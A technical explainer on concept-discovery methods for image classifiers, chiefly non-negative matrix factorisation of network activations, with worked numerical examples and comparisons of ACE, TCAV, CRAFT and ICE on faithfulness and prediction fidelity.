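# Finding concepts in vision networks by factorising their activations

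## Activations, concepts and what faithful means

Concept discovery by factorisation is a family of methods for explaining image-recognition networks. Before such a network outputs a label like "zebra", it turns the image into long lists of numbers. The methods collect these lists from many images, arrange them in a table and split the table into a small number of recurring components, without human labels. Some components respond to things a person can name, such as wheels or grass. The approach dates from 2018, when *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied a factorisation that allows no negative numbers to the inner layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Researchers were still publishing new variants in 2026.

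Researchers turned to factorisation partly because they were dissatisfied with heat maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a label. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) objected in *CRAFT* that a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A component called "wheel" would show what it is, provided that someone can trace the component back to the image and that the network uses it, but factorisation alone guarantees neither condition.

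### What a layer computes

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of small filters, and it applies every filter at every position of its input. At one position, a filter multiplies the patch of input beneath it by learned weights, adds a constant called the bias, and produces one number. With z for the patch at position (i, j), and v and b for the weights and bias of filter k, the formula in the survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) amounts to

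a(i, j, k) = max(v·z + b, 0).

The "max" is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so an activation taken straight from a ReLU is never negative. Non-negative factorisation requires non-negative input, so it can't be applied to a layer that can output negative numbers without some adjustment.

Because a layer applies the same filters at every position, its output is a grid with a vector at each position. Each vector has one entry, or channel, per filter. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures this output as a cube, with two axes for position and one for channel. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) adapted and retrained a version of GoogLeNet whose last grid measures 14 by 14 and has 1,024 channels, so one image produces 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers. Each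 vector describes a region of the image, because earlier layers have already combined neighbouring pixels and shrunk the grid. Fel (2024) explains in *Sparks of Explainability* that this widens the region on which a single entry depends.

To get from this grid to a label, many networks use global average pooling, which *Network In Network* (2013) proposed as a replacement for the large final layers of the time. It averages each channel over all positions and so leaves one vector per image. The step has no parameters to learn, and it throws away location: the average records that some wheel-like pattern was present, not where. *Network In Network* sent the averages directly to the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. Zhou and colleagues put a linear layer in between. Each class has a weight vector θ, and its score for a pooled activation a is θ·a plus a bias. (They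 write the pooling as a sum instead of an average, which only rescales θ.)

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so pooling first and then weighting gives the same class score as computing θ·a at each position and then averaging. The second method splits the score among the positions of the grid, and Zhou and colleagues used this to build a heat map.

### From a direction to a table of factors

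Splitting a network f at one layer gives f(x) = h(g(x)), where g maps the image x to that layer's activations and h maps those activations to the output. A concept in this literature is usually a direction in the space of activations g(x).

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named such a direction a concept activation vector, or CAV. To find the CAV for "striped", an analyst gathers perhaps thirty photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to the boundary. Even a random set of photographs yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and kept only the concepts whose measured effect on the class stayed consistent. The method can find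 only concepts that the analyst thinks to look for.

Factorisation takes the analyst out of the search. Stack n activations as the rows of a table A with p columns, one per channel. A row may stand for a single grid position, as it does for Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, or for a pooled crop of an image, as it does for Fel and colleagues. Then look for two much thinner tables such that

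A ≈ UWᵀ.

The dictionary W has p rows and r columns, and each column is one concept. U has n rows and r columns, and its entries, the coefficients, measure how strongly each concept is present in each row of A. The residual is E = A − UWᵀ. In non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), the task is to minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², half the sum of squared residuals. U and W can contain only zeros and positive numbers, so concepts can add up but cannot cancel each other out.

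Fel and colleagues also use the term CAV for the columns of W, and this usage has lasted. Kim's vector separates images that have the concept from images that lack it, whereas the columns of W are combined to reconstruct activations.

### Four crops and two concepts

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Take a layer with three channels and a dictionary of two concepts, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and suppose that people who look at the matching crops would call them "wheel" and "grass". Four crops have these coefficients and activations:

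| Crop | Wheel | Grass | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 2) |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | (2, 3, 4) |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | (4, 3, 2) |

For example, crop 3 is (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 2). The residual is zero throughout, which never happens with real activations.

Now a fifth crop arrives with activation (3, 5, 1). The dictionary stays fixed, and the task is to find coefficients u₁ and u₂, neither below zero, that bring u₁(2, 1, 0) + u₂(0, 1, 2) as close as possible to it. This is a non-negative least squares problem. Setting the derivatives of the squared distance to zero gives

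5u₁ + u₂ = 11 and u₁ + 5u₂ = 7,

hence u = (2, 1). The rebuilt activation is (4, 3, 2), and the residual is (−1, 2, −1). A plain dot product with each concept would not have done, because the concepts overlap in the middle channel: crop 2 is pure grass, yet its dot product with the wheel vector is 1.

Banning negative numbers made no difference for the fifth crop, but it does for an activation of (5, 0, 0). Ordinary least squares returns 25/12 of wheel and minus 5/12 of grass, and a negative amount of grass makes no sense. The non-negative solution sets grass to zero and refits wheel alone, which gives 2.

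Fel and colleagues point out that finding U and W together is NP-hard in general, and that a solver may stop at a local optimum. With W fixed, the problem becomes convex, so any minimum the solver reaches is the best possible. That guarantee covers only the coefficients of a new image, so another dictionary might have rebuilt the original table just as well.

### Five questions behind one word

Researchers usually claim that methods of this kind give faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed how language-model researchers used the word and found no consistent, formal definition, only different tests chosen for each paper. They also argued for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, because an explanation is an approximation and there will always be some input on which it differs from the model. Work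 on vision concepts has the same problem, with "faithfulness" referring to at least five different questions.

To show how they can differ, we can give the example a final layer with no bias and two classes, "bicycle" with θ = (1, 2, −1) and "lawn mower" with θ = (3, −1, 2).

Reconstruction error measures how closely the concepts rebuild the activations, and it is the quantity that NMF minimises. For the fifth crop, the squared residual is 6 and the squared length of the activation is 35, so the concepts miss about 17 per cent of the squared length. Calculating this error does not involve the final layer.

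We therefore need to check separately whether the rebuilt activation leads to the same prediction. From the original (3, 5, 1), the network scores bicycle at 12 and lawn mower at 6. From the rebuilt (4, 3, 2), it scores them at 8 and 13, so the predicted label changes to lawn mower. Zhang and colleagues measure this prediction fidelity by the share of images that keep their label and by the relative change in the class score. The second measure is stricter because the score can change a lot without changing the label.

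In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found the same failure in a real network. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced the activations with their reconstructions, and passed these through the final layer. With the concepts from CRAFT, Fel and colleagues' method, accuracy on the class "train" dropped to 40 per cent. Bhusal and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so the figure is better evidence that such failures occur than of how common they are. Their theoretical claim that a low reconstruction error offers no control over predictions is slightly too strong. With a linear final layer, the score changes by exactly θ·e, where e is the image's residual, and this cannot exceed the length of θ times the length of e. A small enough residual is therefore harmless, but how small it must be depends on θ, which plain NMF does not use.

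Many papers use "faithful" in another sense, to mean that the ranking of concepts by importance agrees with the effect of removing them. Crop 3, for example, has one unit of wheel and two of grass. Kim and colleagues judge a concept by the rate at which the class score rises when the activation moves in the concept's direction. For the class lawn mower, that rate is 5 for wheel and 3 for grass, which puts wheel first (the two vectors have the same length, so the rates are comparable). But removing wheel lowers the score by 5, while removing grass lowers it by 6 because there is twice as much of it. Ranking by removal therefore puts grass first, even though both calculations are correct.

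The standard tests of faithfulness are based on removal. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes concepts from the rebuilt activation in order of supposed importance, and the output should collapse early if the ranking is good. In an insertion test, the experimenter adds the concepts one by one to a blank activation, and the output should recover early. Fel and colleagues track the class score, while Bhusal and colleagues track accuracy. *ConEx* (2026) still reports "concept faithfulness" as a pair of insertion and deletion scores. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also removes an equal number of randomly chosen concepts as a control, which should be routine. Jacovi and Goldberg note that all such tests assume the parts contribute independently. This is true by construction for a linear final layer, but if h contains further ReLUs, the effect of removing the "wheel" concept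 may depend on whether "grass" is still present.

Some authors instead require the contributions to sum to the output. With a linear final layer they always do, if the residual is counted as a contribution. For the fifth crop, the bicycle score of 12 is the sum of 8 from wheel, 0 from grass and 4 from the residual, and the lawn mower score of 6 is the sum of 10 from wheel, 3 from grass and −7 from the residual. Even a dictionary of random numbers would satisfy this identity, so the sum is informative only when the residual is small. *FaCT* (2025) builds a network designed so that every class score splits into concept contributions, but acknowledges that this does not make the concepts interpretable.

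The remaining question is whether the network uses the concept at all. Grass is present in the fifth crop, and a person may recognise it there, but the bicycle class ignores it because its weights give grass +2 in the middle channel and −2 in the last, which cancel. A removal test catches this, but it can miss a subtler problem. Suppose that wheel and grass occur in equal amounts in every photograph an experimenter collects. All activations are then multiples of (2, 2, 2), a single concept in that direction rebuilds them perfectly, and removing one unit of it lowers the bicycle score by 4. The merged concept does well on every test so far, although half of it is irrelevant to the class. A commenter on the LessWrong post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes "model features" from "dataset features" for this reason, and proposes altering the feature in the middle of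 the network's computation to see whether the output responds as expected. In the merged case, the experimenter would have to alter wheel and grass separately, which requires already suspecting that there are two concepts.

### Meaning to people

None of the five questions is about whether a concept means anything to a human observer. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for how persuasive an explanation is to people. They insist that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need one. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing true about how the model works. Good results with users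 are therefore evidence that an explanation is useful, not that it is faithful.

*ConceptSMILE* (2026) reaches a similar position by comparing explanations on medical images from MedSAM, which outlines regions, with those from a vision-language model. MedSAM's were more faithful for lesions in several datasets, while the vision-language model was particularly consistent for blood vessels. Doctors understand both concepts, so being understandable did not settle which explanation to trust. Conversely, a factorisation could correctly recover a concept that its readers cannot name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ slightly in droopiness, length and surroundings, and allows that a network may learn abstractions for which people have no word.

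### Two meanings of invertible

The word "invertible" causes a similar confusion. Zhang and colleagues mean that one can multiply the coefficients U by Wᵀ to get back to activations, then pass those through h to get a prediction. The inversion is approximate because the factorisation drops the residual, but the resulting loss can be measured, and they set out to measure it.

The other meaning is turning a point in activation space back into an image. Researchers look for ways to do this because people cannot read such a point, as *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) observes. This inversion is much harder because ReLU maps every negative number to zero and pooling discards position. Many different images can therefore share one activation, and a picture generated from a concept is only one of many candidates. Zhang and colleagues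 instead illustrate their concepts with existing photographs in which the concept scores highly, and highlight the relevant region.

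## 1999 to 2019: non-negative factors and clusters in network activations

The idea that non-negative factors pick out parts goes back to an experiment with photographs of faces. In *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, Lee and Seung (1999) used three methods to rebuild 2,429 pictures of 19 by 19 pixels from 49 component images. PCA produced patterns that cover the whole face, some of which look like distorted portraits. Vector quantisation, a form of clustering that rebuilds each face from a single component, produced 49 typical faces. NMF produced mouths, noses and other features in various shapes and positions.

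The difference arises because PCA can subtract components, whereas NMF can only add them. In PCA, an error in one component's mouth matters little, because another component can subtract it. In NMF, a component that contained a whole face would add its mouth to every picture it helped to rebuild, including pictures of people with quite different mouths. Keeping the mouth separate and adding it only where it fits gives a smaller error, so the components shrink to groups of pixels that tend to occur together. Most entries of both U and W are zero.

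Lee and Seung expected that non-negativity would not be enough to find the parts of objects photographed from very different viewpoints or objects whose limbs move, and thought that such cases would need models with several layers. A pixel stands for a fixed place in the picture, so a raised arm and a lowered arm have few pixels in common, but their activations in a deep layer of a vision network may still be similar.

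### How the updates work

Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed two simple procedures for finding U and W. The one for squared error starts from positive numbers and alternates between

U ← U × (AW) / (UWᵀW) and W ← W × (AᵀU) / (WUᵀU),

where the multiplication by each ratio goes entry by entry. In the first rule, AW measures how well each concept matches the data, and UWᵀW measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of a concept, the ratio exceeds 1 and the coefficient grows.

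The fifth crop in the example above has activation (3, 5, 1), and the concepts wheel (2, 1, 0) and grass (0, 1, 2) stay fixed. The activation's dot products with the concepts are 11 and 7. The starting coefficients (1, 1) give the reconstruction (2, 2, 2), whose dot products with the concepts are both 6. The coefficients therefore become 11/6 and 7/6 (about 1.83 and 1.17). The next step gives about (1.95, 1.07), and further steps approach the exact answer, (2, 1).

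This is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, chosen so that the subtraction becomes a multiplication. No entry can become negative, and Lee and Seung prove that no step increases the error. But an entry that reaches zero stays at zero. For the activation (5, 0, 0), the entry for grass drops to zero in the first step, which is correct here, but when W is also changing, an early zero may be a mistake.

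### From pixels to activations

In March 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied NMF to the activations of one image at a time. Each row of A corresponds to a position in that image's grid, and the factorisation sorts the rows into a few groups that a reader can inspect. The article reports that these groups seem more independent and meaningful than groups found without the sign constraint, although they rebuild the activations less efficiently. This impression comes from the writers' experience, not a measurement. The groups are specific to one image, so an analyst has to compute new ones for the next.

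The article points out that an analyst can also factorise the gradient or the attributions (roughly activation times gradient). Factors of the activations describe what the layer detected, factors of the gradient describe what would change the output, and factors of the attributions describe what produced the present output. The groups shown in the article come from activations, so linking them to the output needs a separate calculation.

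A few months later, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, put the activations from whole sets of images into one table. They knew of no earlier use of NMF on a trained network's activations and did not cite the March article, so the two groups probably had the idea independently.

Their method, Deep Feature Factorization, stacks the activation at every position of every image as a row of A. If n images each have a grid of h by w positions, A has n·h·w rows. The order of the rows doesn't affect the result, so the method doesn't use where each row came from. After the factorisation, each column of U holds one number per position. Splitting a column into n pieces and reshaping each one into an h-by-w grid gives one map per image, which Collins and colleagues enlarge to the size of the picture. Because all the images share one dictionary,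 the same concept can have high values on an elephant's leg in every photograph in the set.

### Gymnasts, elephants and the Taj Mahal

Collins and colleagues tried this on iCoseg, a collection of 38 sets of photographs. Each set shows the same objects on one occasion, with a hand-drawn outline of the main object. They chose five sets of between 5 and 41 images and drew their own outlines of the objects' parts. They took activations from the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

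With one factor, the map of a gymnast covers most of her body. Two factors separate her midsection from her limbs, and three separate her arms from her legs. A fourth covers the beam she is standing on. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence of a hierarchy in activation space, with clusters for parts inside clusters for objects. They ran a separate factorisation for each number of factors, and NMF does not force the factors of one run to sit inside those of another, so the nesting does suggest that the activations themselves have some hierarchical structure. This pattern is not guaranteed, though. They warn that a single factor may pick out the background instead of the object.

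They measured the match with the outlines by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the map and the outline divided by the number in either. The scores below are percentages for the whole object, using one factor. The last column gives the scores after a standard step that smooths the map and aligns it with edges in the photograph.

| Set | Best earlier method | NMF | NMF with refinement |
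|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 75 | 65 | 76 |
| Taj Mahal | 91 | 41 | 51 |
| Pyramids | 57 | 57 | 70 |
| Gymnast | 94 | 43 | 52 |
| Statue of Liberty | 94 | 49 | 62 |

Refined NMF scores highest on two sets and trails the earlier methods by 32 to 42 points on the other three, so Collins and colleagues are generous in calling the results comparable. The earlier methods were built for this task, and one of them learned from labelled outlines. Part of the shortfall may come from how Collins and colleagues turn a map into an outline. They keep only values above the 75th percentile, which is about a quarter of all pixels in the set, so an object that fills half of the pixels cannot score more than 50.

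For parts, Collins and colleagues found no existing method that did the same job without labels. With three factors, the gymnast's torso and waist score 38, her legs 33, and her arms and head 22. Some maps cover the right region but miss its edges, which the researchers attribute to the coarse grid. Related versions of VGG gave similar averages, but ResNet-101 did distinctly worse.

A larger test used the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with more varied photographs. The task was to draw a box around the object shared by a set of images. Refined NMF got 43.5 per cent right, compared with 42.0 per cent for the best earlier method. On a related collection with labelled parts, two of three factors for motorbikes were the top and bottom of the wheel. A fourth factor picked out people, who appear in 60 per cent of the motorbike pictures.

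These experiments show that the activations contain enough information to match one leg with another. They do not test whether the network uses that information for classification, because the method does not use the layers after the chosen one. That question hardly applies to two of the image sets, pyramids and the Taj Mahal, because ImageNet has no class for either, so VGG-19 has no score for them that a factor could raise.

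### A descendant in pathology

Matching regions is useful in itself, and pathologists need it for slides of tissue. Gildenblat and Hadar (2024), in *Segmentation by Factorization*, apply the method one image at a time, which brings back the problem that tumour may be the first factor in one image and the third in the next. To get a common set of categories, they cluster pooled activations from 200 small tiles from each of 11,000 slides. They then either match each new factor to the most similar cluster centre, or use the centres themselves as the columns of W and solve only for U. The second option did better in every setting they tried. It also makes finding concepts in a new slide easier, because the dictionary is already known and only the coefficients have to be found.

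The best activations in their tests came from large transformers trained on pathology images. The outputs of these networks can be negative, so Gildenblat and Hadar set all negative numbers to zero before factorising. They call this the simplest choice and leave other options open. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) factorise language model activations and require only one of the two tables to be non-negative. They too report a hierarchy, in which related features reuse the same combinations of neurons.

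### Testing a concept that someone has named

Kim and colleagues had started from the other end. In their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the analyst supplies the concept through labelled examples, and the calculation measures whether a class depends on it. Write hₖ for the part of the network that turns activations into the score of class k, and v for the concept's vector, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for an image x, is the directional derivative

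S(x) = ∇hₖ(g(x))·v,

the rate at which the class score rises as the activation moves a little way along v. The TCAV score is the share of images of the class for which S(x) is positive. If "striped" scores 0.9 for zebras, a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra score in 90 per cent of the zebra pictures.

The TCAV score ignores how large the rise is. With a linear final layer, S(x) equals θ·v for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In the earlier example, wheel and grass raise the lawn mower score at different rates, but both would get a TCAV score of 1. The TCAV score is more informative at earlier layers, where the rate varies from image to image. Kim and colleagues note that one could also use the magnitude.

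To rule out meaningless concepts, they require this score's average over the repeated trainings to differ significantly from 0.5. At one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test removed it.

They also built a test with a roughly known answer. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. A network that relies on captions should do badly on pictures without them, so accuracy on such pictures shows what it relied on. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the image, while for cucumbers their relative reliance on image and caption changed as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely. When 50 people tried to tell from heat maps whether image or caption mattered more, they were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better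 than guessing.

In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave one type of aneurysm a high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with the next grade up. This was consistent with the network's errors, as it often graded mild cases too severely.

### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed the labelled examples and kept the TCAV score. Their method, ACE, takes 50 images of a class and cuts each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments with an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The coarse cuts are meant to catch whole objects and the fine ones textures. ACE pads each segment with grey, enlarges it to the size the network expects, and records its activation. Ghorbani and colleagues used Inception-V3 and one of its later layers, which they picked after trying several.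 (The later method CRAFT reduces the dependence on one layer by repeating its factorisation at earlier layers.)

ACE then sorts the activations into 25 clusters by k-means, which places each segment in the cluster with the nearest centre. It keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre, then drops clusters that have few members or whose segments come from only a few images. Each remaining cluster counts as a concept, and its segments replace the labelled examples in TCAV.

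Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the results with 30 people. In the first experiment, participants had to identify which of six segments did not belong. They were right 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with hand-labelled concepts. ACE had already removed segments far from each cluster's centre, which accounts for some of this coherence. In the second experiment, participants judged four segments of one concept more meaningful than four random segments 95.6 per cent of the time. They agreed less on what to call the concepts, with an average of 56 per cent choosing the most common word or a synonym for it.

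To test how important the concepts were, they added and removed them in 1,000 validation images. Removing the five concepts with the highest TCAV scores made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. Adding the top five to an empty image brought accuracy to "within 80% of the original", which presumably means four-fifths of it. For comparison, they repeated the test with the concepts in random and in reverse order. This comparison matters because some segments are as large as the object, and deleting those would damage almost any prediction.

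Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. In 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified more than 80 per cent of these collages correctly, although a zebra's stripes, for example, no longer formed the shape of a zebra. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. An analyst using TCAV might never have thought to test jerseys, but they appeared in 48 of the 50 training images that Ghorbani and colleagues checked.

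### Four faults of ACE

The first fault is in how ACE prepares its segments. It surrounds each irregular patch with flat grey, which photographs do not normally contain, so the activation may partly reflect the padding. Fel and colleagues object that this filler can bias the explanation. ACE also enlarges the segments, which removes information about their original size. Ghorbani and colleagues count it as a success that ACE puts two car windows in the same concept when one is twice as large as the other. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, treat the same behaviour as a defect because they work on factory inspection, where the size of a hole can decide whether a part is faulty. They cut images into squares and repeat each square until it fills the input, and report better results than ACE on three inspection datasets.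 The repeated squares preserve scale, though they do not look like natural images either.

ACE also allows each segment only one concept. In terms of A ≈ UWᵀ, k-means fills each row of U with zeros and a single 1, as vector quantisation did with the faces. Crop 3 in the earlier example has one unit of wheel and two of grass, and its activation is (2, 3, 4). If the two concepts were cluster centres, k-means would assign the crop to grass, the nearer centre, and the explanation would omit the wheel. NMF uses both concepts and reconstructs the activation exactly. ACE may also split one concept into several. Ghorbani and colleagues found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similar scores, and could not say whether the network treats them differently.

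ACE discards most of the segments it produces. Fifty images cut at three resolutions yield about 7,250 segments, and trimming the clusters leaves at most 1,000. ACE also drops whole clusters based on how often a pattern occurs, with cut-offs such as half or a quarter of the images. Ghorbani and colleagues want to exclude, for example, grass that appears in only one picture of a police van, because it is unrelated to the class. This is sensible for summarising the class, but frequency is a poor guide to what the network uses. A rare pattern may have determined how the network classified the few images that contain it, and ACE discards it before computing any importance score.

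The fourth fault makes the other three hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues call ACE a "one-way explainer" because it extracts concepts from the network but cannot turn them back into a prediction. The segments overlap, most of them have been discarded, and the activation of a whole image is not the sum of the activations of its enlarged pieces, so there is no rebuilt activation to pass through h and no way to calculate prediction fidelity. Bhusal and colleagues did run concept insertion and deletion tests on ACE, using ResNet-34 and 10,000 ImageNet images, and it scored well below three methods based on NMF, one of which was their own. They left out reconstruction error for ACE because it does not reconstruct activations.

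## 2020 to 2021: invertible explanations and the choice among clustering, PCA and NMF

ACE could not turn its concepts back into a prediction, so Zhang and colleagues designed Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE) to do so. Like ACE, ICE finds the concepts of one class at a time, without labels. But it factorises the activations at the positions of the network's grid instead of clustering cut-out segments, so it doesn't need to pad segments with grey or enlarge them, and it discards nothing before the factorisation.

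### To the concepts and back

The analyst picks a class and runs training images of it through the network, up to the last grid before pooling. In ResNet-50 this grid has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels, so each image adds 49 rows to A. After factorising A, ICE keeps W fixed. For a new image, it solves for one coefficient per concept at each position, rebuilds the activations, and compares h's prediction from the rebuilt activations with the original prediction.

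ICE also gives each concept a weight for the class. At the last grid the weight is θ·w, where w is the concept's column of W. At earlier layers h is not linear, so ICE uses TCAV's derivative, averaged over positions and images. The average may not fit any particular image, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues prefer the last grid, where the weight is the same for every input. They also assume, without testing it, that late layers hold the concepts that mean most to people.

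In the photographs that illustrate a concept, ICE highlights the regions where the coefficient is above the midpoint of its range. To explain a single image, it lists each concept's coefficient, its weight and the product of the two. ACE had explained only whole classes.

### What a class score is made of

The product of coefficient and weight is a real share of the class score, which a short derivation shows. Suppose that the grid has S positions. The activation at position s is

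aₛ = uₛ₁w₁ + … + uₛᵣwᵣ + eₛ,

where uₛₖ is the coefficient of concept k at that position and eₛ is the residual. The class score is the average of θ·aₛ over all positions, plus the bias b. Averages and dot products can both be taken term by term, so

score = ū₁(θ·w₁) + … + ūᵣ(θ·wᵣ) + θ·ē + b,

where a bar marks an average over positions. The first r terms are the concept contributions, and θ·ē is the part of the score that the concepts miss. The prediction that ICE rebuilds leaves out θ·ē and keeps everything else.

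For a class with θ = (1, 0.5, −1) and no bias, the earlier concepts wheel (2, 1, 0) and grass (0, 1, 2) have weights of 2.5 and −1.5. The activation (2, 3, 4) is exactly one unit of wheel plus two of grass, so its score of −0.5 is the sum of 2.5 from wheel and −3.0 from grass.

The activation (3, 1, 5) has the same coefficients as (2, 3, 4), because the difference between them, (1, −2, 1), is at right angles to both concepts. ICE would therefore give both activations the same explanation and the same rebuilt score of −0.5, although the network's score for (3, 1, 5) is −1.5. The residual holds 17 per cent of this activation's squared length but two thirds of its score, so an analyst who looked only at the reconstruction error would underestimate how much of the score the explanation leaves out.

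Pooling can also help the analyst by cancelling errors. If an image has only two positions, (3, 1, 5) and (1, 5, 3), both contain one unit of wheel and two of grass. Their residuals, (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1), cancel in the average, so the concepts account for the whole score of −0.5 even though they rebuild neither position correctly.

In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) measured the error that the residual causes in ResNet-50. In each run, they fitted the concepts on half of 25,000 ImageNet images and tested them on the other half. They calculated the worst possible error in the class scores from the size of the residual and the largest factor by which the final layer can amplify it. The actual error was about a tenth of this at the last grid and about a quarter after pooling. The ratio was much the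 same for PCA, NMF, k-means and sparse autoencoders, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Kůr and colleagues attribute the gap to the cancelling just described and to most of the residual lying in directions that hardly affect the final layer's output. These are averages over many images, though, and a tenth of the worst case can still be a large error, so an analyst needs to check θ·ē for the image being explained.

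### Where the sum breaks down

The derivation requires every step after the chosen layer to be linear. In ResNet-50, only pooling and the final layer follow the last grid, so the steps from there to the class scores are linear. Softmax, which turns those scores into probabilities, is not linear, so ICE removes it.

A single ReLU is enough to spoil the split. Suppose that the network replaces negative scores with zero, so that (2, 3, 4) now gets 0 instead of −0.5. There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate what each concept contributes:

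| Calculation | Wheel | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the concept to a blank activation | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Remove the concept from the full activation | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Multiply the concept by the gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two sums do not equal the output, which is 0. The third does, but only because it assigns grass a contribution of zero, even though removing grass would raise the output to 2.5. Kůr and colleagues prove that the three calculations always agree when the path from coefficients to score is linear. They also tested a path containing a ReLU. With 50 concepts at the last grid, the sums from adding and removing concepts were typically off by 3.5 and 4.2 points of class score, while the gradient's sum was off by 0.06. They also derived an upper limit on such errors for smooth functions, but in their test it was hundreds of times larger than the actual error,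 so it is of little practical use so far.

### Keeping the label and keeping the score

Besides counting the images that keep their label, ICE measures prediction fidelity by the relative error

Σ|f(x) − f̂(x)| / Σ|f(x)|,

where f̂(x) is the rebuilt class score and both sums run over the test images. For the two activations above, the original scores are −0.5 and −1.5 and the rebuilt ones are both −0.5. The relative error is 1/2.

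Zhang and colleagues chose a relative measure because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It does depend on where zero lies. With a bias of 10, the same two scores would be 9.5 and 8.5 and the relative error would fall to 1/18, although the absolute error would stay the same. Adding the same constant to every class score doesn't change the network's probabilities. Relative errors from different networks are therefore hard to compare, but they can rank factorisations of the same network.

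Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with PCA and with k-means, which stood in for ACE. All three methods worked on the same grid activations, so the comparison isolates the effect of the factorisation method. It does not test ACE itself, which clusters image segments and then trims the clusters. They used two versions of ResNet-50, one for ImageNet and one for CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They fitted separate dictionaries for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird classes, with sizes from 5 to 50 concepts in steps of 5. For the label measure, they considered only the top five classes as candidates, which is an easier test than choosing among all the classes.

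PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and clustering was worst. More concepts generally meant better fidelity, so an analyst can choose the number of concepts based on how much error is acceptable.

As expected, PCA rebuilds activations well, because by a standard theorem no other set of r directions leaves a smaller squared error on the data PCA was fitted to. PCA also subtracts the average activation first, which in effect gives it one more vector than NMF. The theorem does not cover predictions, which depend on which part of the activation is lost, so PCA's lead on predictions is an experimental finding.

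Zhang and colleagues point out that PCA finds its directions one after another, so the first five stay the same when the analyst asks for ten, while NMF starts afresh with each new number of concepts. A "wheel" that NMF finds among ten concepts may therefore not reappear among fifteen.

Later work broadly agrees with this ranking. *Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on three networks, using photographs of ambulances and camper vans and images of skin lesions. For ResNet-50 on the vehicle photographs, the reconstruction error was 0.38 with PCA, 0.40 with NMF and 0.50 with k-means. With DenseNet-201, however, NMF's error was 0.01 lower than PCA's on both datasets, so the two methods sometimes perform almost equally.

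### The same four crops, split three ways

If PCA is the most faithful, it is fair to ask why anyone would prefer NMF. The four crops from the earlier example, (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2), (2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2), give an idea. Each method gets two components:

| Method | Components | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | 0 |
| PCA | (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), starting from the average (2, 2, 2) | 0 |
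| k-means | (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3) | 8 |

NMF recovers wheel and grass. PCA also reconstructs the crops perfectly, but its first component means "more of both" and its second means "more wheel and less grass", which few people would call concepts. For example, PCA describes crop 3, which has one unit of wheel and two of grass, as the average plus one unit of the first component minus one unit of the second.

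The two k-means centres, by contrast, are plausible averages of real crops, but they point in exactly the same direction and differ only in strength, so both concepts represent the same mixture.

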